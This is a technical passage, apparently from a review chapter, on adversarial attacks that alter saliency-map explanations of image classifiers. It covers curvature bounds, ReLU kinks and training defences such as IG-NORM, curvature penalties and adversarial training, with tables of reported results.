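An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the first security study, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, left accuracy at 0.72, while the single-step method reduced it to 0.30. Projected gradient descent should be the stronger attack, but its ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the budget, while the single-step method used all 0.3. The follow-up study traced the anomaly to this step size. By contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps of 0.5, enough to cover a budget of 8 many times over.

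Giving a weak attack more time doesn't always help. ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature slightly and measuring the change in output. A tree model's output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, so the estimates are mostly zero and the attack moves almost at random. On phishing addresses, XGBoost looked almost invulnerable to ZOO, with an average accuracy of 0.98, and raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that work, reduced the average to 0.36. These attacks targeted predictions, but an attack on a ReLU network's gradient map fails in the same way if the tester doesn't replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. A result that levels off as the attack runs longer is reassuring only if a different kind of search levels off at the same place.

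The opposite error is to count an attack as successful when it changed the explanation by changing the model's output. Suppose a model approves applications with an output above 5, and an attack lowers one applicant's output from 7 to 5.01. The application is still approved, but only barely, and a faithful explanation might well look different. Testers should therefore report how much the output changed, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, and how close the altered input came to the decision boundary.

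A label can also change when the probabilities barely move. Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary misclassification attacks on two CLIP models for comparison. All of the attacks changed the label, although in some cases no probability moved by more than 0.0014. CLIP can spread its probability over many candidate texts, so that the most likely ones have nearly equal probabilities. X-Shift's largest probability changes on ImageNet were about 0.004 for two of the three models, which isn't enough to establish that the labels stayed the same. The share of images that kept their label would measure this directly.

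In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) applied two attacks that change the model's labels to 189 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% with one attack and 45.50% with the other. They then measured how much each explanation map overlapped an outline of the object. Grad-CAM's overlap fell from 34.66% to 32.75% under the stronger attack, and the overlaps for SmoothGrad and LIME changed by less than half a percentage point. These small changes don't show that the maps were stable, because a map that moved from a dog's head to its tail could overlap the outline just as much as before. Only a comparison with the original map would show the move. Nur and Sadat suspect that their measures were too insensitive to detect the attacks.

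Testing explanation methods one at a time also doesn't show whether a single altered image would fool several of them. This matters to a user who compares two methods and becomes suspicious when they disagree. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that six methods were each vulnerable to an attack designed for that method, but they made separate images for each. Researchers could test this by making images against each method in turn and measuring the change in all the others, as Babadi and Karimipour did for different versions of CLIP. An attacker could also add the losses for several methods together and attack them all at once.

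Defences need the most careful testing. If someone smooths a network's explanations, images made to fool the unsmoothed maps will often stop working, but this shows only that the attack targeted the wrong maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing would include it in $g$ and search again. Dombrowski and colleagues ran this stricter test on their own smoothing method, and the smoothed maps were still harder to manipulate. For most explanation methods, though, they ran the attack on the smoothed maps for at most 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for the plain maps, and used a smaller step size. Smoother functions may need fewer steps, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but part of the apparent protection could come from the shorter attack. Running both attacks until neither improves would show whether it does.

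## Why small input changes alter explanations

An attacker can change a saliency map without changing the prediction because a function's slope can change much faster than its value. For example, the graph of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2)$ is a tilted plane with fine ripples. The ripples are only 0.01 high but repeat every 0.031 units, so their sides are steep. The gradient is $(1,\ 2\cos(200x_2))$.

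| $x_2$ | Gradient | Top feature | Change in output since $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | $x_2$ | 0 |
| 0.00785 | (1, 0) | $x_1$ | 0.01 |
| 0.01571 | (1, −2) | $x_2$ | 0 |

The second derivative with respect to $x_2$, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is $-400\sin(200x_2)$. Its magnitude reaches 400, but this is hard to tell from the output.

The inputs that share one output value form a curve when there are two features, and a surface when there are more. Moving along this surface leaves the output unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero and the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat, but a short move along the surface turns it where the surface bends sharply. In the example, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.00785 while lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 keeps the output constant but turns the gradient by 63 degrees.

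### From curvature to a bound

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. Adding up the changes in the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\, dt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le M\|\delta\|,$$

where $M$ is the largest norm of the Hessian on that line. In the example $M$ is 400, so moving $x_2$ by 0.00785 can change the gradient by at most 3.14. The actual change is 2.

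If the attacker moves at right angles to the gradient, the output changes by at most $\frac{1}{2}M\|\delta\|^2$. With $M = 400$, a step of 0.005 could change the gradient by up to 2 but the output by no more than 0.005. Halving the step halves the limit on the gradient change and quarters the limit on the output change, so small steps favour an attacker who wants to change only the explanation.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this bound for any path between the two inputs, with the path's length in place of $\|\delta\|$. Their earlier version, in the 2019 paper on manipulated explanations, covers only paths that keep the output constant. There Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1, writing $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, and use the surface's principal curvatures. These are the rates at which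 $n$ turns as one moves along the surface in each of a set of perpendicular directions. On a sphere of radius $r$, they all equal $1/r$. For a network with softplus activations, the smooth stand-in for ReLU, the result is

$$\|n(x) - n(\tilde{x})\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_S(x, \tilde{x}) \le \beta C\, d_S(x, \tilde{x}).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, in absolute value, in the neighbourhood, $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus bends. The constant $C$ depends on the weights and on the smallest gradient norm in the neighbourhood, because the curvature is at most the Hessian's norm divided by the gradient's norm. For a given Hessian, the surface can bend more sharply where the gradient is small.

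Both results are upper limits, so low curvature guarantees a stable gradient, but an attack can still fail where curvature is high. On the rippled function, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 400 and the path along the curve is 0.0132 long, which gives a limit of about 5.3. The actual change in $n$ is 1.05, and the limit is uninformative here because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

It is more useful to work in reverse and divide an observed change in the gradient by the distance moved, which gives a lower limit on $M$, here $2/0.00785 \approx 255$. A successful attack on a smooth network's gradient is therefore direct evidence of high curvature somewhere between the two inputs.

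Measuring curvature only at the input can't guarantee that an explanation is stable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) bounds the change in the gradient by the neighbourhood's radius times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at $x$. This bound relies on a first-order approximation, which fails for the rippled function. At $x_2 = 0$ the second derivative is zero, so the formula predicts no change in the gradient, even though the gradient does change nearby. A guarantee needs the largest Hessian eigenvalue over the whole neighbourhood, which is much harder to compute.

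### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the edge. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the curvature of such a network's decision boundary is zero or undefined everywhere, so it uses averages of curvatures measured at many sample points.

Dombrowski and colleagues give a two-neuron example in their 2020 paper:

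$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The points where the output is $\sqrt{2}$ form three straight segments that meet at $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The gradient is constant along each segment and changes only where two segments meet. From the bottom segment to the top, it is $(0.71, -0.71)$, $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$.

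A small perturbation budget gives less protection when the function has kinks. On a smooth function, a smaller step allows a smaller change in the gradient. At a kink, even the shortest step across changes the gradient by the full jump, so a smaller budget only reduces the number of kinks within reach. For this reason, the softplus bound grows with $\beta$ and becomes infinite as softplus approaches ReLU.

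For ReLU networks, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace it with a sum over the kinks on the path:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(\tilde{x})\|^2 \le \sum_{\text{kinks}} \prod_l \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2,$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result shows that smaller weights limit the damage, but it says little about a real image. The gradient of such a network is never longer than the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product. Squaring this gives four times the term inside the sum. Beyond four kinks, the simpler argument gives the tighter limit, and a path between two images can cross far more kinks than that.

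### Why more pixels make it worse

Ghorbani and colleagues blame high dimension as well as curvature. They consider a single neuron, $f(x) = q(w \cdot x)$, where $q$ is a smooth non-linear function. To first order, a change $\delta$ alters every feature's gradient score by the same proportion:

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}.$$

Many pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large $w \cdot \delta$. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and its entries are equal in size, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or about $55\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and $388\epsilon$ for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The effect depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$,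 then $w \cdot \delta$ can't exceed that length, however many pixels there are.

The single-neuron example doesn't quite support their conclusion, because every score changes by the same proportion. The ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the map once its scores are scaled to sum to one, as in their own attacks. The neuron's surfaces of constant output are flat planes, even though its Hessian can be large. The argument needs at least two neurons with different weights. The gradient is then $q'(w_1 \cdot x)\,w_1 + q'(w_2 \cdot x)\,w_2$, and the attacker can change the proportions of $w_1$ and $w_2$ in it. Each $w \cdot \delta$ can still grow with $\sqrt{d}$, so the point about dimension holds.

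In a network with more than one layer, the input change that most affects the explanation can also differ from the one that most affects the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would be nearly orthogonal, so the result suggests that the explanation's sensitivity to input changes is largely unrelated to the prediction's.

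### Does curvature predict instability?

Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) report both Hessian norms and explanation stability for small networks trained on CIFAR-10. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the inputs and correlated the gradient maps from before and after. All six networks below use softplus and have accuracies between 84.5% and 86.2%.

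| Network | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 10$ | 504 | 0.34 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 281 | 0.39 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 59 | 0.61 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 39 | 0.67 |
| $\beta = 10$, with a penalty on large weights | 9.5 | 0.64 |
| $\beta = 10$, with a penalty on the Hessian | 8.5 | 0.84 |

In the first four rows, networks with lower curvature have more stable maps, as the theory predicts. But the fifth network's maps are hardly more stable than the third's, even though its Hessian is about a sixth of the size. This is probably because small weights shrink the gradient as well as the Hessian, while a correlation depends only on relative change. If so, the Hessian divided by the gradient, as in the principal-curvature bound, predicts stability better than the Hessian alone. The experiment used random noise, so it doesn't show how stable the maps would be under attack.

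### Claims that go beyond the theorems

Neither paper that Sarpong and Commey cite proves their claim that the change in an attribution can be made arbitrarily large. The 2019 theorem instead puts an upper limit on the change. Dombrowski and colleagues write that explanations can be manipulated "arbitrarily", but they mean that in their experiments the attack closely matched whatever target map they chose. Even this matching has limits, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its gradient can take only finitely many values.

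The difference between two scaled maps is bounded, and so is the difference between two unscaled gradients of a given network. If the network's steepest slope is $L$, no gradient is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. For the rippled function, $L$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the limit is 4.47, and the largest actual difference is 4.

Some function allows a gradient change of any given size under an arbitrarily small input change, with almost no change in output. For example, the second entry of the gradient of $x_1 + (A/k)\sin(kx_2)$ swings between $-A$ and $A$ as $x_2$ changes. Increasing $k$ shrinks both the distance needed for that swing and the resulting change in output. This doesn't show that any particular network allows such changes.

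The same family of functions exposes a problem in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. According to the paper's first theorem, the gradient changes at a rate at most of the order of $L$. With $A = 2$, $L$ stays at 2.24, but the rate is $2k$, which has no upper limit. In the original example, the rate is 400. A limit on the slope restricts how much two gradients can differ, but not how quickly the gradient changes from one to the other.

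Sarpong and Commey also list integrated gradients as continuous in the input, but it isn't always. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with a zero baseline, the attribution is $(1.001, -1)$ at $(1.001, 1)$ but $(0, 0)$ at $(1, 1.001)$, even though the output changes by only 0.001. The straight line from the baseline runs close to the kink at $x_1 = x_2$, so a small change in the input moves the whole line from one side to the other.

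### Is the model or the method at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explanation methods still work correctly under their attacks. The gradient correctly measures how the network responds to tiny changes at one input, before and after the attack. The explanation changed because the network's sensitivity changed, and a steadier explanation would have hidden this. On this view, an unstable explanation may be a useful warning about the prediction. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the curvature around an input also helps determine how small a change can alter the predicted class.

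The case against the gradient is that it can measure the slope correctly and still misdescribe the decision. Suppose a model approves applications when the rippled function is above zero, and an applicant is at $(1, 0)$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, but no change to $x_2$ can reverse the decision, because it never moves the output by more than 0.01, whereas lowering $x_1$ by a little over 1 does reverse it. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(1, 0)$ at this input and $(1, 0.01)$ after $x_2$ moves to 0.00785, so it ranks $x_1$ first in both cases.

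Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) develop this objection for ReLU networks in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A linear classifier has one flat decision boundary, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the linear region around the input. If no boundary passes through that region, the gradient may be perpendicular to an imaginary extension of a boundary rather than to a real one. They point out that attacks that recompute the gradient after every step usually beat attacks that take one large step, which suggests that the first gradient often points in the wrong direction.

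Their alternative takes the gradient at the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For the applicant at $(1, 0)$, this gives about $(1, 0.008)$. They also prove that the ordinary gradient differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most the distance to the boundary times the maximum rate at which the gradient can change. The two gradients are therefore close when the gradient changes slowly. On ImageNet, the distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three networks trained to resist attacks on their predictions. Part of that drop may come from smaller gradients in the resistant networks, because the distance isn't measured relative to the gradient's size.

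Explaining the nearest boundary doesn't remove instability either. When two boundaries are almost equally close, a tiny change to the input can switch which one is nearest. Wang and colleagues also have to use attacks on the prediction to approximate the nearest boundary.

Attacks that transfer between explanation methods offer some evidence about why explanations change. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change a ResNet-50's gradient maps, then applied other explanation methods to the altered images. The integrated gradients explanations also changed, and by more than the SmoothGrad ones. The cause could be a fault in the network or the gradients that all three methods use. A better test would check whether images altered to change gradient maps also change explanations from occlusion or LIME, which use the model's outputs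 but not its gradients.

Attacks on methods that don't use the gradient of the output aren't clearly stronger evidence against the model, because these methods still depend on the network's local slopes. The six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated in 2019 include LRP and pattern attribution, which pass scores back through the layers by their own rules. LRP uses the network's weights to do this, and the 2019 theorem doesn't cover either method. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions, which score training examples instead of features. These functions use gradients with respect to the weights to estimate how much each example affects the loss on a test image. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, after changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

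The most direct evidence comes from a 2020 paper in which Dombrowski and colleagues varied the method and the model separately, using the same noise as before. The second network combines softplus with penalties on large weights and on the Hessian.

| Correlation of maps | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
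| Network trained for low curvature | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Both the network and the explanation method affect the correlation. Changing the network more than doubles the gradient's correlation, but on the ordinary network alone, the correlation ranges from 0.32 to 0.91 depending on the method.

The more stable methods aren't necessarily better. Guided backpropagation may be stable partly because it depends so little on the network, as the randomisation tests suggested. Multiplying a map by the input also makes it more stable, because the input hardly changes. LRP's stability can be read more favourably, because LRP may be describing something like a smoothed version of the network. In the 2019 experiments, gradient maps came to resemble LRP maps as the softplus bends became gentler.

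Which side is right in a particular case depends on the size of change the user cares about. One can test this by changing each feature of the original and altered inputs by an amount that matters in practice and running the model again. On the rippled function, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 at both inputs, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 moves it by less than 0.01 at both. The features' practical effects have stayed much the same, so the gradient is the wrong summary for this purpose. On the product function $x_1x_2$, the same test confirms that the more influential feature changes from $x_1$ at $(2.4, 2.5)$ to $x_2$ at $(2.5, 2.4)$, though the difference in influence is too small for most users to care about.

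## Training models whose explanations are stable

Curvature depends on a network's weights, so a developer can try to reduce it during training. The explanation method stays the same, and the network changes. Most defences of this kind minimise some version of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(g_\theta(x),\, g_\theta(x + \delta)\big)\Big],$$

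where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ is the prediction loss (a measure of how wrong the network is about the true label $y$), and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training data. The second term is the furthest the explanation can move within the perturbation budget, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for stability. For gradient maps, any linear model makes the second term zero. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards linearity, while the prediction loss rewards the bends that make it accurate.

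Even approximating the maximum requires attacking every training image repeatedly as the weights change. If the explanation is a gradient, each update also needs second derivatives. Much of the work on these defences is about finding a substitute for the maximum that takes less computation.

### Robust attribution regularisation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed the first training defence against the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. They don't compare two maps directly. They apply integrated gradients to the loss, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and the altered image $x'$ as the input, so the scores divide the change in loss among the pixels. Their first variant, IG-NORM, minimises

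$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Their second variant, IG-SUM-NORM, minimises

$$\max_{x'} \big\{\ell(x') + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1\big\}.$$

Without the $\beta$ term, this is ordinary adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to maximise the loss while keeping their correct labels. Adversarial training already existed, but in 2017 Madry and colleagues were the first to use strong attacks for it.

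Each training step has two parts:

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for the $x'$ within the budget that makes the expression inside the maximum large.
2. Hold $x'$ fixed and change the weights to reduce the whole objective.

In their 2020 comparison, Wang and colleagues ran IG-NORM with settings under which the search takes seven steps and computes five gradients along the path at each step. The computer must therefore compute 35 gradients, and differentiate them again, before each weight update.

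IG-NORM can penalise a change in the input even when the loss stays the same. Suppose the loss is $x_1x_2$ and an attacker moves the input from $(2.4, 2.5)$ to $(2.5, 2.4)$. The loss stays at 6, so ordinary adversarial training does not discourage the move. The integrated gradients between the two points are $(0.245, -0.245)$. They sum to zero, but IG-NORM penalises the sum of their absolute values, which is 0.49.

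However, users see integrated gradients computed from a fixed baseline, and the penalty doesn't limit how much these attributions can change. If the loss were the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the small step across its kink would change the attribution from $(1.001, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$, but the penalty for that step would be only 0.001. A network with a low penalty therefore still needs testing.

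Chen and colleagues attacked the integrated gradients of their trained networks on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. "Accuracy under attack" is measured under a separate attack on the predictions.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-$k$ intersection | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
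| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
| | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% | 0.68 |
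| | Adversarial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% | 0.75 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

On flowers, adversarial training alone accounts for most of the improvement, raising top-$k$ intersection from 8% to 56%. On clothing, the penalty contributes more: adversarial training alone reaches 46%, while IG-SUM-NORM reaches 72%. IG-SUM-NORM consistently beats adversarially trained models on attribution robustness. Chen and colleagues say this of their models in general, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarial training on clothing and flowers.

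The optimisation also went badly. On MNIST, the prediction loss typically settled at about 1 while the penalty stayed between 10 and 20, and deeper networks trained unstably. Chen and colleagues suspect that these problems come from the second derivatives, or from network designs that are unsuited to stable attributions.

### Penalising curvature

A curvature penalty avoids the inner search. Dombrowski and colleagues penalised the Hessian of softplus networks, which made gradient maps much more stable in their tests with random noise. The penalty can be estimated without computing the full Hessian $H$, because the average of $\|Hv\|^2$ over random vectors $v$ with independent standard normal entries equals the sum of the squared entries of $H$.

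In a ReLU network the Hessian of a class score is zero almost everywhere, so Wang and colleagues penalise the curvature of the loss instead. The loss curves even where the scores are linear, because it converts them to probabilities. If $W$ holds the gradients of the class scores and $p$ the class probabilities, the Hessian of the loss is

$$\tilde{H} = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top.$$

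Their method, smooth surface regularisation (SSR), adds the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde{H}$ to the loss. This eigenvalue takes little computation to find because a much smaller matrix, with one row and column per class, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, that matrix is 10 by 10, whereas $\tilde{H}$ is 3,072 by 3,072.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients of the two scores and $p$ is the probability of either class. Raising the network's confidence from 50% to 99% cuts this eigenvalue by a factor of 25 without changing the gradients. The formula also ignores the kinks where the gradient map jumps. SSR may therefore reduce the penalty without making the maps much more stable.

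In practice it helped moderately. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images with the top-$k$ attack. The Spearman correlations are averages over attack budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Training | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SSR | 0.18 | 81.2% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
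| Adversarial | 0.24 | 82.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) IG-NORM has by far the most stable maps, but its network misclassifies half of its training images. Wang and colleagues found it sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and they report the best of several attempts. A half-trained network may be stable because it has learned so little, so we can't infer much from this row about IG-NORM at a useful accuracy.

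The adversarial training in this comparison was also weak. It limited perturbations to 0.25 in the Euclidean norm, whereas changing every colour value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.7. Training with larger perturbations might have beaten SSR, but would probably have reduced accuracy.

### Penalising changes in direction

A network can reduce a penalty on the Euclidean distance between two gradients by making all its gradients smaller, which leaves the ranking of the features exactly as unstable as before. Several methods therefore penalise changes in direction or correlation. Joo and colleagues' Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC), which Noppel (2026) describes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, uses both distance and direction:

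$$(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\ell + \lambda_1\big(1 - \cos(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(x+\delta))\big) + \lambda_2\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

(Noppel prints the cosine with a plus sign, which would reward gradients for pointing in different directions.) CRC is fast because $\delta$ is random noise rather than the result of an attack, but training may never include the changes an attacker would choose.

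Ivankay and colleagues keep the worst-case search in their framework, FAR, which penalises the greatest dissimilarity between maps within the budget. Evaluators often use Kendall's correlation, which a developer can't optimise by gradient descent because it changes only when two features swap ranks. Wang and Kong avoid this problem in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) by using cosine similarity, which is smooth. The two measures can still differ widely. For example, the maps $(1, 0.01, 0.02)$ and $(1, 0.02, 0.01)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.33, because one of the three pairs has swapped. In a photograph with thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels, a cosine penalty leaves most of their ranks free to change.

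Singh and colleagues instead train the network so that its map resembles the image. If each map is within an angle $a$ of its own image, and the two images are an angle $b$ apart, the maps can be at most $2a + b$ apart. This bound is weak unless the alignment is very close. A cosine of 0.5 between map and image corresponds to 60 degrees, which allows the maps to be 120 degrees apart.

Alignment also assumes that bright pixels should matter more than dark ones. A dark lesion on a bright scan would violate this assumption unless the developer rescales the pixel values. An edge detector also produces maps that resemble the image, so resembling the image is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

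### How much adversarial training already does

For some models, training for stable explanations is the same as training for robust predictions. Chalasani and colleagues prove this in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), and Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$. One such model has a single layer, labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $q(u)$, where $u = -y\,(w \cdot x)$ and $q$ is smooth, convex and non-decreasing, like the logistic loss. The attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$.

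1. The largest possible increase in $u$ is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which the attacker achieves by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts the prediction.
2. The integrated-gradients score of pixel $i$ is $-y\,w_i\delta_i$ times the average slope of $q$ along the way. For this attack every score is non-negative, so the sum of their absolute values is just their sum, which by completeness equals the rise in loss.
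3. No other attack gives a larger sum of absolute values. No $|w_i\delta_i|$ can exceed $\epsilon|w_i|$, and convexity makes the average slope greatest when $u$ rises most.

Adding the original loss gives

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1 = q\big(u + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x'),$$

which is the objective of adversarial training.

The equivalence fails when pixels can have scores of opposite sign under the worst attack, as in the product example. For deep networks, Chen and colleagues show only that adversarial training corresponds to penalising the plain sum of the scores, in which large positive and negative changes can cancel out. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) accordingly treats attributional robustness as an extension of the objective for robust predictions.

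The one-layer case is also unusually easy because, as with the single neuron discussed earlier, the gradient map is the same for every input once scaled. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's feature maps, also analyses a single layer. It gives the integrated-gradients score of pixel $i$, from a baseline $x_0$, as a factor common to all pixels times $(x_i - x_{0,i})\,w_i$, so a small change to the image can reorder only pixels whose scores were already close. Neither theorem covers deep networks, so experiments are needed to measure how well adversarial training stabilises their explanations.

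### Does the benefit last on larger datasets?

Kamath and colleagues report that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones. On ImageNet, they compare a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Top-$k$ intersection was lower for the adversarially trained network with the gradient (0.17, against 0.38) and integrated gradients (0.19, against 0.26), but higher with DeepLIFT (0.56, against 0.29).

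These figures come from random noise rather than a worst-case attack, so they don't show how the two networks would compare under attack. DeepLIFT is a clear exception to the general claim. Allowing small shifts also removes part of the loss. With a three-pixel allowance, recall for integrated gradients was 0.71 before adversarial training and 0.73 after.

ImageNet differs from the smaller collections in the number of images, the number of classes and the resolution, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, offer some evidence that resolution isn't the whole explanation. They trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels. Their score is the largest change they could find in the gradient map, with maps scaled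 to length 1, minus a term for any change in the network's outputs. The score can be at most 2, and lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: change in map | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: change in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Softplus throughout training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
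| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Adversarial training helps here under a worst-case search, but a large learning rate does better and adds no computation. The gradient penalty takes about four times as long. The learning rate is the size of each change to the weights, and training with a large one tends not to settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the network then also curves less as the input changes. The two are connected because, if $A$ is the first layer's weight matrix,

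$$A(x + \delta) = \Big(A + \frac{A\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x,$$

so changing the image has the same effect on the first layer as a particular small change to its weights.

The measured gains may be overestimates. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of class scores. This gives their attack non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so they don't replace ReLU with softplus. But those derivatives reflect only the conversion to probabilities and contain no information about nearby kinks in the network, so an attack that uses softplus might find larger changes in the explanations.

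The benefit also often does not extend to attention maps, which show how a transformer distributes its attention among image patches. Each patch gets a share of the attention, and the shares add up to one. Large learning rates concentrate attention on fewer patches, and a concentrated map can change more. With two patches, attention can go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. If neither share may exceed 0.6, the largest change is from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$, a distance of 0.28. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the requirement that shares add up to one, the benefit returned, though it depended heavily on the activation function.

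### Training on attacks against explanations

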